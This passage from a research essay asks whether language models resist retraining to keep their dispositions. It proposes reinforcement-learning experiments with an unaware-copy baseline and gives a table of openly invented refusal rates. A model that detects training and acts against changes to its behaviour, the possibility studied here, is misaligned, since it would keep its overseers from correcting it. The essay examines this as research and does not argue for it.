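The threshold *τ* is a true reference signal, because a programmer can read and change it without altering the weights. It corrects deviations in only one direction. Because it was added from outside, its success doesn't show that the model already had a target of its own, just as installing a thermostat doesn't show that a room already had a target temperature. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. They caution that none of the three models they studied was a frontier model, that the users were simulated, and that parts of the character may be in the weights without showing up in activations.

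### Two lasting changes

An environment test on a language model would need at least two lasting changes to the training conditions and a baseline without correction. Ji et al. and Huang et al. instead followed models through short runs of reverse training. Over such short runs, even a passive system can seem to resist change if it responds slowly.

The baseline depends on the kind of return. For supervised fine-tuning, it could be a network of the same design trained from scratch under only the new conditions. If the old model eventually settled into the same behaviour as this network, its earlier training would only have delayed the change.

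Researchers would need reinforcement learning, in which the model's own answers affect the updates, to test whether a model acts to preserve its dispositions. The baseline could be an identical copy that gets the same rewards but no information that would let it tell it is in training. The table gives invented refusal rates for such an experiment.

| Training conditions | Copy without correction | Model that doesn't oppose change | Model with a gain of 3 |
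| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Rewards favour some compliance | 60% | 60% | 75% |
| Rewards favour more compliance | 40% | 40% | 70% |

In the last column, the model shifts by 5 points where the copy shifts by 20, and by 10 where the copy shifts by 40. Both ratios are 1/4, which gives a gain of 3, and the defended value is 80% in both cases. With only one change, researchers couldn't tell a weak correction from a strong one whose target had moved. If the model instead stayed at 75% after the smaller change but fell to 55% after the larger one, it would be 15 points above the copy both times, and its correction would probably have reached its limit.
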